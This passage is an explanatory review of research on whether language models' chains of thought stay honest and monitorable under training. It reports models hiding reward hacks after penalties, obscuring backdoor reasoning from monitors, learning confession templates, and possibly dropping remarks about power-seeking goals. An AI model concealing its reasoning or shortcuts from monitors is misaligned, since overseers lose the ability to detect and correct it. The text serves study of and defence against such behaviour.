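Google reported a similar effect in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

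Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't acknowledge rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it acknowledged fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty had removed more than half of the problem, even though the problem had grown slightly.

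For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the fall, although the comparison is between only two runs. The penalty's effect was milder than in OpenAI's experiment, since the model still acknowledged nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning at the end.

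### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

In some experiments of this kind, the reasoning stayed readable even though the reward seemed to favour concealment. In 2026 Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah proposed, on Google DeepMind's safety research blog, a way to predict when a model will obfuscate its reasoning. They divide the total reward into an outcome reward, which they call the output reward, and a CoT reward. The output reward shapes the computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a high-scoring output, while the CoT reward shapes only the words. Their prediction depends on whether the words that score well can also describe that work truthfully.

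The CoT reward and the output reward are **in conflict** if reasoning that earns a high CoT reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. The standard example is penalizing any mention of cheating when the model can pass its tests by cheating. The rewards are **orthogonal** if some text earns a high CoT reward and also describes that computation accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, since a model can still write out its plan to cheat in capitals. The rewards are **aligned** if writing text that earns a high CoT reward requires the model to do computation that improves its output. A reward for logically sound steps can work this way, because a model that actually follows sound steps will reach the right answer more often.

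Kaufmann and his co-authors tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, a model inserted a backdoor into code while the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a coin's state through a series of flips while the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability collapsed under in-conflict rewards. On the coin task, for instance, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. Monitorability stayed high under orthogonal rewards, as predicted. It also stayed high under aligned rewards, a weaker result than the predicted improvement. In-conflict rewards were also markedly harder for the models to optimize, so some earlier experiments may have found no obfuscation because their training was too short or too weak.

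A small calculation shows how a conflict arises. In the arithmetic task, a professor's guess is right three times out of four. Suppose the model gets the sum right on its own 30% of the time and, to discourage copying, a developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions the guess.

| Behaviour | Outcome reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the guess and mention it | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
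| Copy the guess without mentioning it | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Attempt the sum | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Silent copying earns the highest reward, and a larger penalty would not change that, because a silent copier never incurs it. The table also suggests why a penalty can help at first. A model that always mentions the guess when it copies earns more by attempting the sum (0.30) than by copying (0.25). Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so it moves the model towards attempting the sum until the model starts to copy silently in some of its answers. OpenAI's experiment followed roughly that course.

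Whether the penalty is an in-conflict reward depends on the task and the model. If the professor were right only one time in five, or if the model could do the sum correctly 95% of the time, attempting the sum would earn the most reward and the model would have nothing to hide. The same penalty can therefore be harmless in one training environment and harmful in another. It can also switch between the two during a single run, as the model gets better at the task or discovers a new shortcut.

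To classify a reward before training, a developer can start by listing the ways a model could earn a high output reward, including unintended ones. For each, the developer writes reasoning that truthfully describes it and scores that text with the proposed CoT reward. If the truthful text loses points that a less truthful text would keep, the two rewards conflict. A length penalty passes this check on problems with a short truthful solution but fails on problems that need more steps than the penalty allows. A reward for admitting the influence of a cue passes because the admission doesn't lower the output reward, although false admissions may score well too.

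Listing the shortcuts is difficult because developers rarely know every one in their own training environments, and the ones they miss matter most. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI's models found more complex exploits as the company scaled up its training.

The framework also assumes that the model's reasoning is already transparent and that the computation that matters takes place in the written steps. Kaufmann and his co-authors argue that current models tend strongly towards transparency on hard problems. The framework relies largely on this tendency when rewards are orthogonal, because a truthful high-scoring text exists but nothing in the reward makes the model choose it. The second assumption fails in cases like the borrowed physics answer, where the user's remark can sway the model without any written step. The text can then change without making the answer worse, so a reward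 that merely favours confident, textbook-style derivations might remove admissions of the remark's influence even though it counts as orthogonal.

### Grading by accident

Anthropic, like Google, has graded reasoning unintentionally. It disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function during training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this error as at least the second independent incident at the company. A separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, concentrated near the end of its training.

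Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, estimates that a few hours of work would have exposed the larger error. It suggests reading a random sample of 100 of the reward function's exact inputs. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance of finding at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%. A more sensitive check is to change only the chain of thought in an attempt and see whether the reward changes. Developers can automate this and run it on far more than 100 samples.

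In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect the problem, scanned its earlier training runs and found that it had made the same mistake in some of them, where the language models that graded attempts could read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

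OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect, and showed Redwood Research its evidence before publishing. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. The monitorability score described by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that score. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on various features of the reasoning, and those features did not change, even though it nearly always used more affected samples than any released model had seen.

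Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare but important statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power, and that the grader marked down only those attempts. That would be 15 attempts per million (the review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to drop such remarks without changing an average monitorability score.

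Whether so little pressure could have any effect depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guesses that it was ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning swayed the grader in 1% of the affected attempts, which the evidence can't rule out, then up to 1.5 billion tokens of training put some pressure on the reasoning. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI partly addressed this concern with its own experiments, but those tested features such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and different features may change at different speeds.

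The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the training suppressed mentions of worrying goals. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the training had not punished it for writing about actions. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model had such goals. The loss could also carry over to later models, since developers train them partly on the outputs of earlier ones.

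### Pressure that spreads from the outputs

Training still puts some pressure on a model's chain of thought even when the developer hides it from every grader. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final output, so training that changes one also changes the other. If a grader penalizes answers that mention a shortcut, the model may become less likely to mention shortcuts anywhere, including in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 and were particularly concerned about training outputs to comply with usage policies. Redwood Research notes that researchers have since observed the effect.

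Spillover may matter more than the accidents do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into their chains of thought than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he thinks this is mainly due to spillover, because the models don't distinguish sharply between where to think and where to answer, and sometimes think in the answer, which graders are meant to see.

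Baker and colleagues list several weaker pressures that could also teach a model to hide things. If developers fix only the flaws in training environments that a monitor flags, training keeps rewarding the exploits the model doesn't write about. If users see summaries of the reasoning when they choose between responses, training on their choices indirectly rewards reasoning whose summaries they prefer. They also list length penalties. At the time, the researchers had found no evidence that their own fixes had taught a model to hide things.

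### How well models can control what they write

Concealment takes some ability as well as an incentive. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks meant to measure that ability. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to write only in lower case. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that follow their instructions.

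The 13 models in the study, all older than GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, then kept failing. Larger models did somewhat better. Models did worse the longer they reasoned. The score of one 7-billion-parameter model fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

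Those results were reassuring but quickly became outdated. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, so it does not always fall as steeply as it did in the small mathematics model. Cheng points out that in the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than any current model. Nobody knew its score when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

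*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These results come from testing models before their release, according to AISI's shorter account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told.

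The same tests measured how much models can do with no written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. This gives some reason to doubt that serious misbehaviour will need written planning, since models can now do much more without it.

A low controllability score offers little protection against a bad reward. CoT-Control measures whether a model can follow an instruction it has just read, but the model in the 2025 experiment learned concealment over many rounds of training, without being instructed to conceal anything. OpenAI also cautions that direct pressure on the reasoning could reduce monitorability even in models with low controllability scores.

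### Why a truthful grader is not enough

Even if a developer avoids all of these errors and rewards only true reports about what influenced the answer, a perfect record in training would not guarantee honesty afterwards. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check.

Imagine two models. The honest one, h, reports what actually influenced its answer. The other, s, reports whatever the grader would conclude after investigating. Developers can reward reports only on questions where the grader is able to reach a conclusion. If the grader is right on all of those questions, the two models give identical reports, h(x) = s(x) for every training question x, and so for any reward R that depends only on the question and the report,

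Σ R(x, h(x)) = Σ R(x, s(x)), summed over the training questions.

Adding more questions of the same kind or using a more careful grader leaves the two sums equal. If the grader is sometimes wrong, s does better than h.

In the physics example, the grader can run the question with and without the user's remark, so both models learn to write that the user's opinion changed the answer. Later, both models assess a loan application, and the applicant's postcode sways their decisions. Nobody has tested for the influence of postcodes. The honest model mentions the postcode, while the other gives the ordinary financial reasons a grader would expect.

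This argument rules out a guarantee of honesty but leaves open which model training will tend to produce. Reporting a real influence may be simpler for a network than predicting a grader's conclusions, in which case training would favour honesty. Tests on new kinds of cue provide evidence about this, but only to the extent that those cues resemble the influences that matter in use. The equation would not hold for a reward that also depended on how the model computed its report, because h and s compute their reports differently, but designing such a reward would require knowing which internal differences indicate honesty.

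### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

The most cautious response is never to base rewards on the chain of thought. OpenAI says it remains committed to not applying optimization pressure directly to its frontier models' reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic's position has been less settled. Redwood Research says Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to rewards because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority. It adds that Anthropic relied little on monitoring the reasoning in its case for the safety of Mythos Preview.

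Baker and colleagues accept that, with this restraint, a developer may have to deploy a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning informative. They call this a monitorability tax. Part of it can be avoided, since a company that does not want users to see raw reasoning can have a separate model summarize it and leave the original unchanged.

Keeping graders from reading chains of thought also helps less than it seems to, because chains of thought can become less informative for other reasons. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Mikulik and many co-authors (2025) asked developers to consider how all their development decisions, not only their rewards, affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that one of those co-authors was OpenAI's chief scientist, but that the company's commitment did not prevent the drop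 in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. Redwood Research argues that outside critics and company staff should not focus so much on accidental grading that they neglect spillover and inherited habits.

If the reasoning is going to change anyway, there is a case for pushing it in a good direction. Kaufmann and colleagues found no loss of monitorability under aligned rewards, and Baker and colleagues leave open the possibility of supervising part of the reasoning, or of using rewards based on measures of faithfulness or legibility. But a developer who wrongly judges a reward to be aligned will find the mistake hard to see, because the reasoning looks better by a measure that has stopped working, and the developer has lost the monitor that might have exposed the error.

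That asymmetry justifies a strong presumption against CoT rewards in the large training runs that produce deployed models, where no one has a complete list of the shortcuts. The presumption is much weaker in narrow settings where the developer can independently establish what influenced the answer, such as a cue planted by an experimenter. The developer can then check the trained model against what is known about those influences, and use a second monitor that played no part in the reward. If the model's behaviour stays the same while the second monitor's recall falls, the model is learning to hide its reasoning, and the developer can stop the training.

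## Rewarding a model for disclosing what changed its answer

Hase and Potts use the cue test to train models. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), rewards a model for reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would have answered without the cue.

### One question through the training loop

One of their example questions is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. Option A is four times as strong, and option B is twice as strong. B is correct because gravitational force is proportional to mass. If this question were in the training set, it would go through five steps.

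1. **Paired prompts.** A program adds the comment "# correct answer, do not show to LLM" to option A and keeps a second copy of the question without it. The comment is one of six training cues, which also include a tick, a fabricated answer key and a professor's opinion. Four out of five cues point to the wrong option.
2. **Sampling.** The model, gpt-oss-120b, answers both copies. It chooses B without the comment and A with it. In the second case its reasoning merely states that A is correct.
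3. **Prediction.** The simulator reads the question with the comment, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the clean copy. Nothing in the reasoning suggests B, so the simulator predicts A. It is wrong, and the reasoning counts as unfaithful.
4. **Rewriting.** An untrained copy of gpt-oss-120b rewrites the reasoning. Its instructions are to argue strongly for B, state that the comment is making it change its answer, and finish with A. The result might read: "Doubling the mass doubles the force, so I would answer B. But a comment marks A as correct, so I will answer A." If the simulator now predicts B, the rewrite becomes a good example. Otherwise the copy tries again, up to ten times.
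5. **Training.** The model learns from the rewrite as a good example and from its original reasoning as a bad one.

If x is the question with the cue, r⁺ and y⁺ the good reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ the bad ones, the loss is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term falls as the good example becomes more probable, and the second falls as the bad one becomes less probable. Setting λ = 0.4 gives bad examples less weight than good ones. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The loop runs for up to six rounds, using new answers from the partly trained model each time.

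Both examples end in A, so the loss does not directly teach the model to resist the comment. Hase and Potts set the weight R to 5 when the reasoning corrected the simulator's prediction or made it wrong. Most reasoning that corrects a prediction comes from questions where the cue changed the answer, because the simulator rarely guesses from the answer alone that the cue changed it. A larger R can therefore teach the model to follow cues more often. With R at 5, the rate at which large models followed cues stayed roughly constant.

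After training, gpt-oss-120b works out that the force doubles and writes that the marked answer, A, "seems wrong physically", but still gives it. Its answer is no better than before, but a reader can now see where it came from.

### How much more the models disclosed

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b separately on four datasets: SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, two sets of ethics questions and a set of law questions. The monitor's G-mean, which accounts for both the flipped answers it catches and its false alarms, rose by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, its recall rose from 12% to 87%, while its false-positive rate stayed below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

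Asking for disclosure worked less well than training for it. The best of four prompts, which told Qwen3-235B how the simulation test worked, raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort made little difference.

Rewriting also did better than pure reinforcement learning (RL), which sampled eight attempts per question and rewarded the ones that helped the simulator. On MMLU, CST with rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while RL took more than ten. On cues held out of training, rewriting reached 81% and RL levelled off at about 67%, even though Hase and Potts had chosen the simulator that suited RL best. RL also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, whereas with rewriting it was 133 words. RL probably did worse because it can reinforce only the admissions a model happens to produce, and at first the model produces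 few.

The improvement carried over to other subjects. After training only on MMLU questions, gpt-oss-20b improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including one of medical exam questions. Larger models also gained more. On unseen cues, Qwen3-4B rose from about 35% to 61%, and Qwen3-235B rose from about 35% to 70%.

Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. In a separate test on science and engineering questions, accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%.

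### Where disclosure did not improve

The second version of CST replaces planted cues with more varied changes written by a language model. One original question describes a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground, and asks whether it follows that he is hiking. The changed question puts him on a mountain trail. The model being trained answers no to both. Before training, its reasoning for the first answer was that he might be on a street, so the simulator wrongly predicted that the trail would change the answer. After training, its reasoning was that he might just be standing there, and the simulator correctly predicted that the answer would stay the same.

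Such improvements were rare. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. Reading the reasoning added 2.4 points to its accuracy on SNLI, up from 1.5, and 3 points on one of the ethics sets, also up from 1.5. On the other ethics set and the law questions, the simulator improved only because the answers became easier to predict. On MMLU, its accuracy fell slightly.

One cause is that rewriting is harder for these questions. It succeeded for at most 70–80% of them, compared with nearly all of those with planted cues. Another is that the model cannot tell which feature of the question it needs to explain. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue into the changed question, so the model had to guess which cue would appear and describe in advance how it would react. If it discussed a comment marking an answer and the changed question cited a professor, its reasoning did not help the simulator.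 People who inspect a model's reasoning are often in the simulator's position, since they want to know about influences that nobody pointed out to the model.

The method also largely failed on dissuading cues, which argue against an option. On a two-option question, a professor who rules out A is in effect recommending B. Dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as persuading cues did (18% versus 22%), but training raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading cues. Hase and Potts trained on four dissuading cues and tested the same four on new questions, so unfamiliar cues cannot explain the failure. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but did not generalize to new ones. Hase and Potts compare this to older findings that language models handle negation badly.

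Training with one version of CST also showed no transfer to the other. Teaching a model to admit deference to professors did not make its other reasons more predictive, and teaching it to give more predictive reasons did not make it more likely to admit that deference.

### Teaching disclosure before reinforcement learning

The CST results don't show whether a model would keep disclosing its use of a shortcut after later training that rewards the shortcut. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with a related method, verbalization fine-tuning (VFT).

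They first found questions where a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the model didn't acknowledge it. Claude 4 Sonnet then edited the model's reasoning from the clean version of the question, which had no cue, changing as little as possible so that it gave the cue as the reason for the new answer. When the cue hadn't changed the answer, they used the clean reasoning unedited. They fine-tuned Llama on these examples, which included only two kinds of cue.

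RL came next, with a deliberately faulty reward. Nine out of ten prompts contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by giving that answer. No reward depended on the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues then measured how often the model exploited a cue without saying so:

undetected hacks = (1 − verbalization rate) × cue influence rate

The researchers compared VFT with RL alone and with bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore cues. The figures are averages over the five cues not used in VFT.

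| Training before RL | Verbalization before RL | Verbalization after RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models learned to exploit the cues at least 99% of the time, so they differed only in what they disclosed. Consistency training did worst because the model first learned not to mention the cues, and RL then taught it to follow them again.

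Admissions rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward ignored the reasoning, because when the model mentions a cue in its reasoning, it usually goes on to follow it. Before RL, the VFT model followed the unfamiliar cues about 10.5% of the time, and it mentioned a cue in about 3% of the answers the cue had not changed. Out of 1,000 answers, then, about 105 followed the cue, 45 of them openly, and about 27 others mentioned it without being affected. Leaving aside wrong answers that matched the cue by luck, 45 of the 72 answers that mentioned the cue earned the reward (63%), compared with only 60 of the 928 that didn't mention it (6%). RL therefore reinforced discussing the cue. In a model that starts with few admissions, silent copying becomes dominant first.

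The admissions also became less informative. Before RL, most included both the cue's answer and the one the model would otherwise have chosen. Afterwards, a typical admission was "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which leaves unclear whether the hint mattered. Turpin and colleagues counted such ambiguous statements as admissions. The average of recall and specificity rose from 68% to 77% during RL, then fell to 57% as the model came to mention the cue almost every time. Mentioning it that often has no downside in this environment, because following the cue is nearly always the rewarded choice. Turpin and colleagues suspect that a more realistic mix of tasks would avoid the problem.

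The models learned to follow three cues about 70% of the time even though those cues were left out of RL. The rate of undetected hacks was 15% with VFT, 63% with RL alone and 66% with consistency training. But consistency training is the better choice if a developer has no faulty reward to worry about. Before RL, a cue influenced 2.5% of answers without the model disclosing it after consistency training, compared with 6% after VFT.

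The shortcuts in this study were simple enough to take without any written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, a model that has learned to discuss exploits might find some it would otherwise have missed. They also warn against penalizing the model for admitting to an exploit.

Hase and Potts compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b, where CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and VFT by 5. The comparison did not include the later RL that VFT is meant to prepare for, so it is unclear whether CST's larger gains would last.

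### Rewarding explanations given after the answer

A model can also disclose influences in an explanation written after its answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give such explanations using RL, without any rewriting.

In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might say instead that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the word "secretly". With I = 1 if the inserted text changed the answer and M = 1 if the explanation mentions it, the reward is

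r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion gets no more reward than one that never does. They ran the experiment on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using random words and, separately, remarks such as a teacher's opinion as the insertions.

They measured the result by the correlation between I and M, which started near zero. It rose to 0.54 with Llama and 0.40 with Qwen for random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 for opinions. If the model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means that mention and influence agree in 83% of cases. They report the same two figures for opinions in a different experiment, so one pair may be a copying error.

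In one experiment, models learned through fine-tuning to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. But when they had to explain their answers freely, they still left out influences they could detect.

RL made explanations shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence, so they gave the reader less information. Cheah and colleagues call writing less a risk-averse strategy, because it makes the model less likely to mention something irrelevant.

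They also checked for parroting, because a model could mention an insertion just by copying large parts of the prompt. The overlap ratio is the number of distinct words an explanation shares with the prompt, divided by the explanation's length. It did not rise significantly in explanations that correctly mentioned an insertion. This rules out wholesale copying, but a stock sentence with one inserted word would barely affect the ratio.

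Another weakness is that their labels for influence came from the model before training, and its answers may have changed since. Higher scores could partly reflect answers drifting towards the old labels. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that explanations can still match a model's current behaviour when some labels are outdated. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model's explanations followed its current behaviour rather than its original behaviour as long as at least about 70% of the labels matched its current behaviour. At 60%, the explanations matched neither.

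Other methods also put the admission after the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on confessions, in which a model writes a separate confession and is rewarded for its honesty independently of its reward for the task, so confessing doesn't reduce its task reward. But these methods leave the chain of thought unchanged, so it may still be misleading.

### Has the model only learned a confession template?

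CST's rewriting instructions specify most of what the admission should say and in what order, and trained models follow them closely. On a legal question, Qwen3-235B argues for one option, says it would choose it, then writes that because a Stanford professor prefers the other, it "will defer to his judgment." Perhaps the model has learned when to produce such an admission without learning what drives its answers.

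The false-positive rate below 3% on SNLI rules out a template of confessing every time. A high G-mean alone does not rule out a second template, confessing whenever the final answer matches the cue. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right without a cue, four out of five cues point to the wrong answer, and cues flip 16 answers in 100, the average for the unseen cues. In 26 of the 100 questions, the model's own answer already agrees with the cue. The template catches all 16 flips and makes 26 false confessions among the other 84 answers, a false-positive rate of 31%. Its G-mean is √(1 × 0.69), or 83%, slightly above the 81% that CST reached on unseen cues in MMLU. The SNLI result is better evidence against this template, which would produce far more than 3% false positives there as well, but that result comes from cues used in training.

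A fairer test uses only answers that match the cue, so the template can't use a match to predict whether the cue changed the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built such a test. The cue had changed the answer in half of their cases, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without it. They had fine-tuned two Qwen models on explanations of thousands of odd behaviours found in ordinary use, none involving planted cues, and then asked why the model had answered as it did.

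| Model and cue | Blamed the cue when it mattered | Blamed the cue when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, cues in MMLU | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cues in MMLU | 70% | 29% |

Before training, the smaller model almost never attributed its answer to the cue. Afterwards it often did, and almost as often when the cue had not affected the answer as when it had. It had learned a confession template that nobody had written for it. The larger model was more selective, but it still attributed its answer to the cue in about 30% of the cases where the cue had made no difference. These models were not trained with CST, so the result shows how this failure can happen but does not establish that it happened in Hase and Potts's experiments.

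The smaller model did better when trained to answer a narrower question. Karvonen and colleagues trained another copy to answer yes or no when asked whether removing something from the prompt would change its answer. When asked about removing the user's opinion, it correctly said yes in 82% of cases and wrongly said yes in 9%. As in the experiments by Cheah and colleagues, detecting an influence was a separate skill from mentioning it unprompted in an explanation.

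A model may also confess to influences that were never there, and a false-positive rate does not count these confessions. Turpin and colleagues found some after VFT. On ordinary questions with no cue, the model sometimes wrote that its "data" indicated an answer, or that it was biased towards the first options it had considered. They could not tell whether the model had invented this bias or really had it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer case, in which a control model with no implanted quirk made a specific, misaligned-sounding confession when questioned.

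Success on unseen cues shows that the model has learned more than particular phrases. The six cues that Hase and Potts held back include a memory from school, a user who fears being fired, and a ouija board. But each suggests an answer without giving an argument for it. A general rule, "if you follow a suggestion, say so", would cover all six and would also explain why the training did not help with generic changes to a question. Cheah and colleagues found one small sign of broader learning. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.18 on opinions, which suggests it had learned some link between influence and disclosure. Qwen did not show this, and neither model transferred from opinions to random words.

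It may be fairly easy to make a model more willing to mention cues in general. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this without fine-tuning, by adding a fixed direction to a model's activations as it wrote. In the largest of their three models, Gemma-3 12B, a direction derived from one cue worked about as well on others. On MMLU with the professor cue, the share of answers that mentioned the professor rose from 62% to 89%, while the share that agreed with the professor stayed at about a third. Among the answers that agreed, the share that didn't mention the professor fell from 31% to 5%, which is a real gain for a monitor. But more than half of all answers now mentioned the professor without agreeing, so a mention alone is weak evidence that the cue influenced the answer.

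In ordinary use, the influences on a model's answer often look nothing like suggestions. Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the parameters a and b. To disclose this influence, a model would have to recognize that the parameter names had misled it, and a rule about following suggestions would not help. Training on explanations of such cases gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

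Karvonen and colleagues also asked whether a trained model uses knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks. They trained two models on the same data about one of them, and both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. The self-reports could therefore rest on learned generalizations about how such a model behaves, without access to what happened in the particular case. Earlier work with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction with planted cues, so the question is open.

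An admission could also be true because training changed how the model reaches its answer, which has little to do with self-knowledge. Both CST and VFT build their examples by taking the reasoning the model writes when there is no cue and adding a change of mind. These examples may poorly describe what the untrained model did, since a cue can distort how a model weighs the evidence from the start. But a model that learns to write this way may begin to answer this way, first solving the problem in writing and then deliberately deferring to the cue. Its reasoning would then be faithful. A developer could test this by deleting the sentence in which gpt-oss-120b decides to follow the comment, letting it continue from there, and seeing whether it now answers B.

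## Making the answer depend on the written steps

A model can learn to disclose cues and still take its answers straight from the prompt, without relying on its written reasoning. Another group of methods tries to ensure that anything influencing the answer passes through that reasoning first. If a professor's guess can affect the answer only through the written reasoning, a reader is more likely to find it there.

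### Separate contexts and separate models

An early attempt changed only the prompts. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had one of Anthropic's models break each question into subquestions and answer each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model separately asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers from those dates. A user's opinion about the original question cannot sway the subanswers unless a subquestion repeats it.

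When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with an ordinary chain of thought and by 9.2 points with this method. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed 33.6% of answers with this method, compared with 9.6% with chain of thought. The separate contexts seem to matter most for resisting suggestions, because a suggested answer lowered accuracy by 29.1 points when the model wrote its subquestions and answers in a single context. Suggestions still had some influence with separate contexts, since the model sees the original question again when it combines the subanswers. The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 86.0% to 81.8%.

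Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, turned to training. They had found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it reasoning that supported a different one. Their method, FRODO, divides the work between two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. The answering model trains on each question x twice, once with correct reasoning r⁺ and the right answer y⁺, and once with altered reasoning r⁻ and the wrong answer y⁻ that follows from it. The main part of the loss is a weighted sum of

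−log P(y⁺ | x, r⁺) and −log P(y⁻ | x, r⁻)

A model that ignores the reasoning cannot do well on both terms, because the question is the same in each. With a 3-billion-parameter model, giving the answering model altered reasoning lowered its accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 39.9 points after this training and by 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning. On a second dataset, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points.

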